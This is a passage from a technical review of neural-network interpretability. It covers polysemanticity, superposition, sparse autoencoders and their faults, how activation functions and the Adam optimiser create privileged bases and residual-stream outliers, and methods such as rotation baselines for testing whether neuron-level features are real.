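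A weakness of this experiment is that the task doesn't require a hidden ReLU. If the hidden layer has biases, they become large enough during training to keep its neurons positive, where ReLU does nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which a network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with two neurons per feature. With 100 features and 40 neurons, the neurons were still monosemantic when each feature was active 30% of the time. A few were slightly polysemantic at 10%, and all of them were highly polysemantic at 0.1%. In between, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights. Many neurons in language models also seem to respond most strongly to one feature and more weakly to a mix of others.

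The threshold depends on the loss as well as the task. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse features. With squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the rest. With errors raised to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors more heavily, each neuron contributed to 10 to 12 features.

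Many features of language are much sparser than anything in these experiments. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a person with a modest public presence, who comes up in fewer than one token in a million. In modular addition, by contrast, a network uses its few frequencies on almost every input. Based on the toy models, we would expect clean neurons for modular addition and mixed ones for much of language, so the single-frequency families aren't evidence against superposition.

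### Polysemantic neurons by accident

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al., 2023) calls this incidental polysemanticity. The random starting weights make each feature slightly stronger on some neurons than on others, and training can amplify the difference until a single neuron represents that feature. If two unrelated features start out strongest on the same neuron, that neuron may end up representing both.

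Their earlier report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, works this out for a network much like the first toy model, with no biases and at least as many neurons as features. It adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the hidden activations. The pressure to represent a feature increases each of its weights in proportion to the weight's size, while the penalty shrinks them all at the same constant rate. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and the others shrink to zero. The threshold rises during training until only one neuron represents the feature.

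With m neurons, any two features have a 1/m chance of starting out strongest on the same one. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the neuron positive and the other negative. The ReLU on the output can then separate them without interference, so both stay. There are about n²/2 pairs among n features, and half of the pairs that share a neuron have opposite signs, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons. With 256 features, the formula predicts 64 such neurons in a layer of 256 and 4 in a layer of 4,096. It matched experimental results across this range fairly well.

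The training data never contained two features at once, and a commenter on the report predicted that most of the effect would disappear if it did. The researchers replied that unrelated features seldom occur together in practice, but they agreed that someone should test the prediction. The set-up also needs neurons that can take negative values, which rules out ReLU neurons but not gated ones. The researchers suggest that other networks might separate the two features by context instead.

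Making the layer wider could distinguish the two explanations. If features share neurons because the network has too few, the sharing should disappear once there are as many neurons as features. Accidental sharing declines only in inverse proportion to the number of neurons and persists until that number approaches the square of the number of features, or about 65,000 neurons for 256 features. Retraining from new random weights should also help, because accidental pairs would change at random from run to run, whereas in the toy models of superposition, the features that share a dimension depend partly on which ones tend to occur together.

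It is hard to tell from a single trained network whether a neuron responds to several features because of superposition or by accident. Overlapping feature directions don't settle the question, because features that share a neuron by accident also overlap. Recovering more features than the layer has dimensions would establish superposition, but it wouldn't explain any particular neuron. Shi and colleagues write that researchers have not yet measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

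The loss used to train language models may also make neurons polysemantic. This loss is cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the right token. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the model predicts that feature's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among the other three tokens, for a loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron responds to two features, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The loss is therefore lower when the neuron is polysemantic, even though there is no superposition. Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active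 at a time, and these still had polysemantic neurons.

Some neurons only appear to mix features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that the inputs that activate a neuron may share a word form. A neuron that responds to both river banks and savings banks may just be detecting the word "bank".

### Early and middle layers of language models

The toy models predict that a language model will contain both kinds of neuron, depending on the feature. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a feature is present from the activations of at most k neurons. If a probe does well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature closely.

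"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" looked in the early layers for neurons that recognise two-word phrases such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security" but mostly not to either word in other combinations. Each also responded to many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but these were different for each neuron, so the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. Phrases suit superposition particularly well because only one phrase of a given length can end at a given token, so the network never has to represent two of them there at once. The first quarter of the layers also combined unusually large input weights with negative biases, which a network needs to filter out interference.

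The middle layers contained neurons that seemed to represent a single context, such as French text, Go code, or US patents. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these features are important enough to each get a whole neuron, which avoids interference. This is consistent with the toy models, because a context like French applies to nearly every token of a document and is therefore active alongside many other features. In the 70-million-parameter model, setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% and barely affected the loss on other text. In the largest model, the corresponding rise was only 0.2%, so no single neuron mattered much there.

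Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to be certain that these neurons were monosemantic, because a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary text. Clean neurons can also be mistaken for superposition. If a probe needs several neurons to detect athletes, the feature might be in superposition, or there might be a separate clean neuron for each sport. They found neurons for individual sports, most of which responded to anything about their sport, while the supposed hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada.

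### How a sparse autoencoder works

To find features that don't lie along neuron axes, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a model's activations after the model itself is finished. For an activation vector x, it computes a strength for each entry i in a large dictionary,

f_i = ReLU(e_i · (x − b) + c_i),

and then rebuilds the activations as

x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i d_i.

Here d_i is the unit-length direction of entry i, and training sets all the directions and constants. The loss is the squared distance between x and x̂ plus an L1 penalty on the strengths. The penalty is needed because 512 activations can't determine 4,096 strengths unless nearly all of the strengths are zero, and the penalty favours such solutions.

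Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. An SAE trained on a second model, which started from a different random initialization, had a very similar feature (correlation 0.91).

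No single neuron does the same job as the Arabic feature. Only one neuron had any Arabic among its 20 strongest examples, and only one of those 20 was Arabic. The feature's direction draws on at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the SAE's features were much more monosemantic than the model's neurons. They chose features that were easy to check for this close study, but they also argued from ratings of a wider sample that the typical feature was interpretable. These results are from 2023 and concern a very small model. Researchers have since found sparse circuits of ordinary neurons for grammar.

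### Known faults of sparse autoencoders

An SAE doesn't reproduce the activations exactly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the activations with the output of their 4,096-feature SAE, the model kept 79% of the benefit of its MLP layer, measured against setting the layer to zero. The largest dictionary raised this to 94.5%. Widening the dictionary may not remove the error completely. Shi and colleagues cite a curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to SAEs of different sizes on Google's Gemma 2 9B. It levels off with about 19% of the variance unexplained, though this extrapolates beyond the sizes they measured. Some of the error is also systematic, since a linear function of the activations could predict between 15% and 72% of it in several sets of SAEs.

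The features also depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. With 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. With 4,096, they found three, which responded mainly to letters, to digits, and to base64 that encodes ordinary text. With 16,384, they found many more. They called this feature splitting and took it as a sign that the model has clusters of similar features, which a small dictionary merges. The distinctions they checked were real, but it is unclear which dictionary size, if any, gives the model's own features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) attributes splitting to features that often occur together, and predicts that it can happen even in small dictionaries.

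Absorption is a related fault, in which a general feature stops responding when a more specific one does. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "dog" along perpendicular directions, each with strength 1, and both are active on the word "dog". An SAE with a separate entry for each has an L1 penalty proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If its "dog" entry points halfway between the two directions, that entry alone can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. The penalty therefore favors an "animal" entry that responds to every animal except dogs. Anyone who used that entry to detect animals would miss dogs, and the reconstruction error would not reveal the problem.

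High scores on standard tests don't guarantee that an SAE has found the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues, as reported by Shi and colleagues, kept parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. On a test that uses written descriptions to predict when features are active, these SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also came close on a probing test and matched the fully trained SAEs on a test of editing facts. Other tests show a larger difference. For example, when researchers edited a known circuit that picks out the right name in a sentence, an SAE with random directions did much worse than trained ones.

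Even with a correct list of features, the weights between them would be hard to interpret, because overlapping features also produce connections that reflect interference. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they have come to see interference weights as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, rather than its behaviour on one example.

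## The case that training decides: changing the activation function and the optimiser

The first two views predict what neurons represent from the network's structure. On the third view, an elementwise activation function only makes alignment possible, and whether it happens depends on the loss, the optimiser, the training data and any regularisation (penalties on large weights or activations). Researchers can test this by changing one factor at a time and checking whether the alignment changes.

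### Moving the privileged directions

If features align with neurons because the activation function acts along the neuron axes, a function that acts along other directions should make features align with those directions instead. Bird tested this with the Spotlight Resonance Method, which takes two privileged directions and turns a cone, the "spotlight", through a full circle in the plane containing both. At each angle, the method measures the fraction of the layer's activation vectors that point into the cone, whatever their length. In the main experiments, the cone included vectors within about 26 degrees of its centre (a cosine of at least 0.9). If the activations cluster around the privileged directions, the fraction rises whenever the cone passes one of them and falls in between.

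The networks were very small. One was an autoencoder for MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, and the layer Bird measured had only 24 neurons. Bird applied tanh along 48 other directions instead of to each neuron. Before training, very few activations fell inside the cone at any angle, which is expected because in 24 dimensions a cone of this width contains fewer than one in a billion of all possible directions. After training, the fraction of activations inside the cone rose and fell in step with the privileged directions, and in some planes it peaked at around 90% of the test images. In many other planes it stayed close to zero, so the network seems to have used only some of the directions.

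In an even smaller network, with 10 neurons and 20 privileged directions, Bird repeated the count in planes through the neuron axes and in random planes, and found no regular signal in either. The planes through the neuron axes showed one small peak, which Bird considers insignificant.

The measured layer had no activation function immediately before it, so the function couldn't have pushed the activations into clusters directly. Training must have shaped the weights to produce the clusters. Bird also trained the networks by gradient descent with momentum, without normalisation or regularisation, to avoid favouring any axes in other ways.

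The evidence that the clusters mean something is weaker. In a larger autoencoder for CIFAR, a set of small colour photographs, activations along one privileged direction were strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses. Bird interprets this direction as detecting woodland scenes and the absence of sky and water, but picked the examples by hand and describes the interpretations as subjective. Some other directions showed no difference between classes.

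### Removing the privileged directions

These experiments don't show whether the activations would have clustered anyway, with the function only determining where. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, therefore compared ordinary tanh with an isotropic version:

elementwise: f(x)_i = tanh(x_i)

isotropic: f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) × x/‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x. The two functions give the same result for any vector that lies along a neuron axis but differ elsewhere. Elementwise tanh turns (2, 0.5) into (0.96, 0.46), which points about 12 degrees further from the first axis. The isotropic version gives (0.94, 0.23), which is shorter than the original vector but points the same way.

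Activations tended to separate into discrete clusters around the privileged directions with elementwise tanh, but remained continuous with isotropic tanh. Bird found the same contrast with variants of leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. An isotropic network can still form clusters if the data lead to them, but its activation function no longer makes them more likely. Bird used autoencoders because a classifier has one output for each class, which could itself favour certain axes.

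In preliminary results, clustering came with higher reconstruction error, so a network with more interpretable neurons might perform slightly worse.

In an isotropic network, what one neuron represents depends on which axes the analyst chooses. Bird shows that one can rotate the layers on either side of a weight matrix until each neuron on one side connects to only one neuron on the other, without changing the network's outputs. Such a rotation can still affect later training, because some optimisers depend on the axes.

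### ReLU and tanh

ReLU and tanh both privilege the neuron axes because they are elementwise, but this shared property doesn't determine what the neurons respond to. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of random points into two classes of two clusters each. In the tanh networks, all the neurons came to respond to the difference between the classes. In the ReLU networks, some neurons did this, but others responded more to one cluster than to the other in the same class, a distinction that the task didn't require.

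They traced the difference to the slope of the activation function. During training, each input changes a neuron's input weights in proportion to the slope at the neuron's response to that input. ReLU has a slope of 1 for inputs that activate the neuron and 0 for all others. A ReLU neuron therefore learns only from inputs that already activate it, which strengthens whatever preference its random starting weights gave it. Tanh is nearly flat at both ends, so inputs that already produce a strong positive or negative response barely change its weights. The neuron learns mostly from inputs to which it responds weakly, which evens out its preferences within a class.

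To check this explanation, Alleman and colleagues clipped ReLU so that it stayed at 1 for inputs above 1. The clipped function is flat at both ends, like tanh, but still treats positive and negative inputs differently. Networks that used it behaved almost exactly like tanh networks. Shifting an ordinary ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect.

The training data also affected the neurons' preferences, so the activation function doesn't determine them by itself. When the clusters were at the corners of a square, with each class on opposite corners, neurons in both tanh and ReLU networks developed preferences within classes. Enough noise in the inputs also made tanh networks behave more like ReLU networks.

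The contrast between ReLU and tanh also appeared in networks with 5 or 10 hidden layers and in image classifiers, including ResNet-18, though its size varied. But the measurements in these larger networks described the geometry of the whole layer, which a rotation would leave unchanged, so only the results from the small networks show what happened to individual neurons.

### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network feeds the activity of its hidden layer back into that layer at each time step. Neuroscientists use such networks as simple models of the brain, and some train a single network on many tasks to see whether its neurons specialise. In networks of 256 neurons trained on 20 cognitive tasks together, the neurons often formed clusters, each active in a different subset of the tasks. Silencing one cluster mainly harmed the tasks in which it was active. One cluster, for example, specialised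 in tasks that required responding in the opposite direction to the stimulus.

Whether such clusters formed depended mostly on the activation function. Across 256 networks with different settings, more than 80% of those with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh, or with a version of tanh that replaces negative values with zero, had only two, the fewest the clustering method could return. The starting weights and the penalties on weights and activity mattered much less. The comparison is weakened by the fact that the networks came in two designs, and with either version of tanh, only one design ever learned all 20 tasks.

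The order of training also affected how specialised the neurons became. Neurons in the same kind of network mixed tasks much more when the network learned the tasks one after another, with a penalty that protected what it had already learned, than when it practised them all together.

The clipped ReLU results suggest that both versions of tanh gave so few clusters partly because they are flat at each end. Flatness can't be the whole explanation, though, because sigmoid is also flat at both ends and gave a different result from tanh when Tolmachev and Engel (2025) compared them in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*. They trained 100 recurrent networks of each of six kinds, with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh, and with or without a rule that each neuron must be either purely excitatory or purely inhibitory. In the main task, a network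 had to respond to either the motion or the colour of a stimulus and ignore the other. Neurons in the ReLU and sigmoid networks had similar patterns of selectivity, while the tanh networks were clearly different from both, with most neurons in one central group and a few far outside it.

Tolmachev and Engel also fitted a simplified circuit to each of the best networks. The context signal suppressed the units for the irrelevant stimulus in the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, but in the tanh circuits it pushed these units to the flat top of the activation function, where further input had no effect. The activation function therefore affects which algorithm a network learns, as well as how the network divides that algorithm among its neurons. Some of the differences in selectivity existed before training, but training made them larger.

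### Outliers in the residual stream

Special coordinates also appear in the residual stream, where no activation function acts and the symmetry argument predicts no privileged basis. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain residual coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. A feature stored along a random direction would instead be spread over all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size on each.

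In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates went beyond ±6 on at least one token in a batch of about 131,000. To avoid relying on a threshold, they also measured the kurtosis of each token's coordinates after subtracting their mean. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and the figure is higher when a few extreme values dominate.

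The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space closely follow a bell curve, as do the coordinates of a sum of many random directions. So if the model stores its features along random directions, the kurtosis should be about 3.

For example, suppose 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last coordinate is 20. The kurtosis is then about 74. A random rotation would spread the outlier over all the coordinates and bring the kurtosis back to about 3. Elhage and colleagues also found that the kurtosis of the model's residual stream was far above 3 before a random rotation and almost exactly 3 after it.

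A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the coordinates are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they aren't, because features along the axes could themselves follow a bell curve. It also says nothing about what a coordinate represents. (Some researchers subtract 3 and report the "excess kurtosis", which is zero for a bell curve.)

Layer normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the outliers, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and multiplies each by its own learned gain. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single gain for all coordinates and doesn't depend on the axes. The model performed just as well, and the outliers remained.

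Numerical precision was another possible cause, but an experiment gave it little support. Computers lose accuracy when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. Randomly rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, while retraining from different random weights changed it much more.

They then trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a block reads from or writes to the residual stream. One model used the same rotation for every block. Its residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared in the coordinates where the blocks did their computations. The other model used a different rotation for every read and write, and the outliers almost disappeared from both sets of coordinates. Both models performed about as well as the original, so the outliers are unnecessary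 for good performance. They seem to arise when many layers use the same coordinates.

### Testing Adam directly

These results suggested that the cause was Adam, the optimiser used to train the model. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. This gives each weight its own step size, so the direction of a step depends on the axes. If the first gradient for two weights is (4, 1), gradient descent moves them in proportion to 4 and 1, but Adam moves both by the same amount, which turns the step 31 degrees away from gradient descent's. If we rotated the axes so that the gradient lay along one of them, both methods would step in the same direction.

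In the model with a shared rotation, Adam updated weights stored in the blocks' own coordinates, and the outliers appeared in those coordinates. Elhage and colleagues still considered Adam only the most likely cause, because they had identified it by elimination and another mechanism might also be involved.

In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter transformer on simple children's stories using either Adam or gradient descent with momentum. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. The excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about zero with gradient descent.

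Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, made a wider comparison that included their own optimiser, OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam rotates the gradient by a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates, and rotates the step back. The table gives their results for a version of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

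| Optimiser | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| Gradient descent with momentum (8 times as long) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| Gradient descent without momentum (8 times as long) | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

OrthoAdam is the most informative case because it differs from Adam only in the axes it uses, and models trained with it reach nearly the same perplexity. When Kaul and colleagues combined it with a change to attention in a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the kurtosis on tokens after the first fell from 352 to 3.0.

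But outliers may also have causes other than Adam. All the models in the table used a normalisation with a single gain, and a modified softmax (the function that turns attention scores into weights) that lets an attention head attend to nothing. With OrthoAdam and ordinary layer normalisation, the kurtosis was 188, and with OrthoAdam and a separate RMSNorm gain for each coordinate, it was 381. Per-coordinate gains therefore produced outliers even when Adam wasn't working along its usual axes. Elhage and colleagues found that Adam also produces outliers without such gains. Ordinary softmax brought outliers back too, mainly on the first token of the text.

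It is unclear whether the outlier coordinates represent anything. Kaul and colleagues suspect they don't, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input. *S2D* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress outliers, likewise treats their extreme size as mostly a by-product of optimisation. But Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found by sparse autoencoders align with these coordinates.

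Adam's preference for certain axes extends beyond the residual stream. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, trained pairs of transformers that began by computing the same function and differed only by a rotation of the queries and keys within each attention head. Each pair kept computing the same function under gradient descent, apart from rounding errors, but diverged at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. Singh shows that RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor also depend on the axes, whereas Muon and Shampoo, which treat each weight matrix as a whole, don't. The only rotations and reflections that don't affect Adam are reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates, which are the same changes of basis that tanh allows.

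### Specialised coordinates in vision models

An outlier coordinate might have unusual values without carrying any useful information. Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, tested coordinates by what they can predict. They used the activations of vision models to predict one person's fMRI responses to photographs. They then ranked a layer's coordinates by the size of their regression weights, kept only the top few percent, and refitted the regression.

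Rotating the activations makes no difference to a prediction that uses all the coordinates, but it can make a large difference to one that uses only a few. If a small number of coordinates carry most of the useful information, they should predict much better than the same number from a randomly rotated copy. Robinson and Bonner also compared the model's own coordinates with principal components, the axes that capture the most variance. Their score is 0 if the model's own coordinates do no better than random ones and 1 if they do as well as principal components.

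In some vision transformers, the residual coordinates of layer outputs scored about as high as principal components, even though these outputs, unlike neurons in an MLP's hidden layer, have no activation function. Among models with the same architecture, those trained to match images with text, or trained on images without labels, had more specialised coordinates than those trained to classify labelled images. The loss wasn't the only difference, however, because the image-text models also used different data.

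Robinson and Bonner suggest that an optimiser that keeps separate statistics for each weight might be responsible, but they didn't vary the optimiser. Their results also come from a single person's brain. A coordinate can help predict brain responses without representing one recognisable thing, so the study shows that information is concentrated on certain coordinates but not that they are monosemantic.

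### Consequences for the other two views

Bird's results partly support the view that neurons are the right units, because they show that an activation function can draw activations towards particular axes without Adam. But ReLU and tanh produce different results, so knowing that a function is elementwise isn't enough to predict what the neurons will respond to. In the residual stream, a coordinate can also stand out because of the optimiser, so unusual statistics are weak evidence that it represents a feature. The single-frequency families in modular addition don't have this problem, because researchers checked the neurons' activations and weights against a working algorithm.

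The recurrent networks bear on the view that features are distributed, because they show that mixed neurons don't always result from a shortage of neurons. Among networks of the same size trained on the same tasks, some had many specialised clusters and others had almost none. Bird goes further and suggests that superposition itself may be a consequence of elementwise functions. The toy models of superposition needed an elementwise ReLU on the output, which is consistent with this suggestion, but they don't show whether an isotropic function would also have worked.

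None of these experiments tests the main argument for superposition, which concerns networks where sparse features far outnumber neurons. The activation-function experiments used small networks and didn't vary how many features the data contained or how sparse they were.

Both influences are present in the MLP blocks of language models, where the neurons have an elementwise activation function and developers have usually trained the weights with Adam or a variant of it. Adam might therefore strengthen the alignment of features with neurons, but the optimiser experiments measured its effects in the residual stream and attention heads, not on MLP neurons.

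## How to test whether a neuron family is real

The three views partly disagree about what counts as evidence. A group of neurons that all seem to respond to frequency 14, or to French text, may be a real part of how the network works. It may also be a product of the researcher's method, because in a layer with thousands of dimensions one could perhaps find something recognisable along almost any direction, and sorting neurons produces groups whether or not the network uses them. Several tests can help tell these possibilities apart, and each guards against a different mistake.

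### The rotation baseline

The rotation baseline repeats a measurement on a randomly rotated copy of the layer. Take two neurons in a network that adds modulo 113, and suppose that their activations for the number j are

h₁ = cos(2π × 14j/113) and h₂ = cos(2π × 41j/113)

Each neuron has all its variance at one frequency. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and u₂ = (h₁ − h₂)/√2

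The two waves are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so each accounts for half the variance of u₁ and half that of u₂. The largest share at any one frequency has therefore fallen from 100% to 50%. But the rotation loses no information, because (u₁ + u₂)/√2 equals h₁. It also preserves every linear readout, since a readout is a weighted sum of the coordinates, and rotating the weights along with the activations leaves that sum unchanged for every input.

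A linear probe that detects frequency 14 perfectly on the neurons would work equally well on the rotated copy, so its success is not evidence that the neurons are special. The variance explained by one frequency, however, does differ between the two. A measurement supports a claim about neurons only if it comes out better for the neurons than for their rotated copies.

Researchers record the activations after the activation function, multiply them by a random rotation, and repeat this for several rotations. They also have to repeat any selection on each rotated copy. For example, the ten clearest neurons in a layer should be compared with the ten clearest coordinates of each copy.

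Beating the baseline shows that the neuron axes are special, but not that each neuron represents one feature. In a wide layer, each randomly rotated coordinate mixes nearly all the neurons, so even a neuron that is 60% one feature and 40% another could easily beat one.

### The chance level for a single frequency

A neuron with random weights still favours some frequency slightly. For p = 113, the 56 frequencies explain about 2% of the variance each on average, but the largest share is bigger than that. If the 113 weights are independent draws from a bell curve, the shares have the same distribution as the pieces of a stick broken at 55 random points. The expected size of the largest piece is

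(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/56)/56 = 4.61/56 ≈ 8.2%

The sum in brackets is the 56th harmonic number. Among 512 random neurons, the largest share of variance at one frequency would typically be about 18%. A layer of random neurons would therefore probably contain some with a 15% share, which might look like mild specialisation.

This chance level is too low for a trained network. The embedding of the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied contained mainly five frequencies. If an embedding contains only five equally strong frequencies, a neuron that reads from it with random weights has an expected largest share of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or 46%. The neuron would look far more specialised than chance even though it was not tuned to any frequency. A rotated copy of the trained layer contains the same five frequencies, so it gives a fairer comparison than random weights over all 113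 numbers.

### Rotation in image classifiers

The best-known rotation test is in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), which examined whether recognisable concepts appear along most directions or only along special ones. Earlier researchers had reported no difference between single units and random combinations of them. Bau and colleagues used images labelled for 1,197 concepts, such as colours, textures, objects and scenes, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%, and compared these with the regions labelled for each concept. They scored each match by dividing the area of overlap by the total area the two covered, and counted a unit as a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04.

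Bau and colleagues applied this to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, trained to recognise places. When they rotated the layer at random, the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops. In this layer, recognisable concepts lie along the neuron axes much more often than along arbitrary directions. The low threshold means many "detectors" match their concept only loosely, though they found that other thresholds didn't change how networks compared with one another.

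A longer paper from the same group, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), confirms that the rotation destroyed no useful information. They froze AlexNet's early layers and retrained the last three from scratch, with or without a random rotation in between. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) rotated a layer of a small image classifier before its activation function, froze it and retrained all the later layers, but the network could not recover. When they did this to one layer after another, the error rose about as much as if they had never trained the frozen layers at all. Zhou and colleagues seem to have found the opposite because they rotated the layer after its activation function. As the symmetry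 argument predicts, the next matrix can undo a rotation only if no elementwise function comes in between. Rotating before the function therefore tests whether the basis is privileged, but to find out whether features align with it, researchers have to rotate after the function and count the features.

### Agreement between training runs

A pattern in one network might be an accident of its random starting weights. Researchers can check this by training a second network from different starting weights and looking for neurons with similar responses. They have to match neurons by their responses because the order of the neurons differs from run to run, but they don't have to decide what any neuron means.

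If each neuron in one network is independently paired with its best match in another, a wide layer will seem similar to almost anything because it offers so many candidates. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, illustrate this with two three-neuron networks that have nothing in common and a third network that contains copies of all six neurons. Independent pairing gives each small network a perfect score of 1 with the large one, although the small networks score 0 with each other. The paper's own measure, which counts every neuron in both networks equally, gives each small network a score of 0.5 with the large one.

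Khosla and Williams used this measure to compare image classifiers with different starting weights, designs or training data. In every comparison, and in both early and late layers, the two networks' neurons matched less well after one network was randomly rotated. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025), Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues extended the comparison to brains. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images.

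Brown and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They paired the neurons of two trained networks one-to-one to maximise their similarity, then measured how similar the pairs were. The similarity stayed far from perfect and barely changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. Except in the narrowest networks, two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones. A plausible reason is that untrained neurons all respond to a few simple properties of an image, such as brightness, so good matches are easy to find.

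These findings are compatible because the two groups compared trained networks against different baselines. Neurons in separate runs can match better than rotated copies while remaining far from identical. The results suggest that training favours certain axes but doesn't lead to a unique set of neurons. Brown and colleagues made the neurons of two networks much more similar by giving both networks the same two frozen early blocks, so some of the variation probably starts in the first layers.

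de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, ran a similar test on 12 language models, using residual stream coordinates instead of MLP neurons. They matched each coordinate of one model to its best counterpart in another, using some sentences to choose the match and others to score it. The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but it had the same sign in all 12 pairs of models. Their method allows free choice of matches, which may inflate both numbers, but the rotated copy has the same width as the original, so this can't easily explain the difference.

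They also tested whether single coordinates track known properties of language, such as grammatical correctness or how pleasant a word's meaning is. The models' own axes again did slightly better on average than random ones, with correlations 0.02 to 0.05 higher. Rotations optimised for the task did much better than either, and one of them worked for all 16 sets of properties at once. That is not very surprising, because a rotation in about a thousand dimensions can easily place a couple of dozen directions on separate axes if they are roughly perpendicular. Still, the result shows that most of this information doesn't lie along the models' own axes.

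Networks could also agree on axes because certain axes help them perform their task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers either to match the axes of a reference network or to avoid matching them. The networks trained to match were more accurate, whichever layer they had to match, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. However, the measure of matching also depends on the geometry of the whole layer, so networks trained to avoid a match may have lost useful geometry as well as useful axes.

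In modular addition, comparing neurons directly across runs would miss real similarities. One run may use frequency 14 where another uses frequency 2, and waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated. The similarity appears only after relabelling the inputs so that the frequencies match, as McCracken and colleagues did. So failing to match neurons across runs doesn't prove that the families are accidental.

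### Reading and writing the same feature

A neuron can respond to a feature that the rest of the network ignores, or it can use that feature for something unexpected. Researchers can check this by comparing the neuron's input side with its output weights. In modular addition, they find the main frequency on each side separately and count how often the two match. Yip et al. and Swaroop both found that they match in nearly all neurons.

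How often a neuron's input and output frequencies match by chance depends on how many frequencies the network uses. For p = 113, unrelated frequencies would match in about one neuron in 56 if the network used all 56 equally often, but in one in five if it used only five. A match in 30% of neurons would therefore be strong evidence that the frequencies are related in the first network, but weak evidence in the second.

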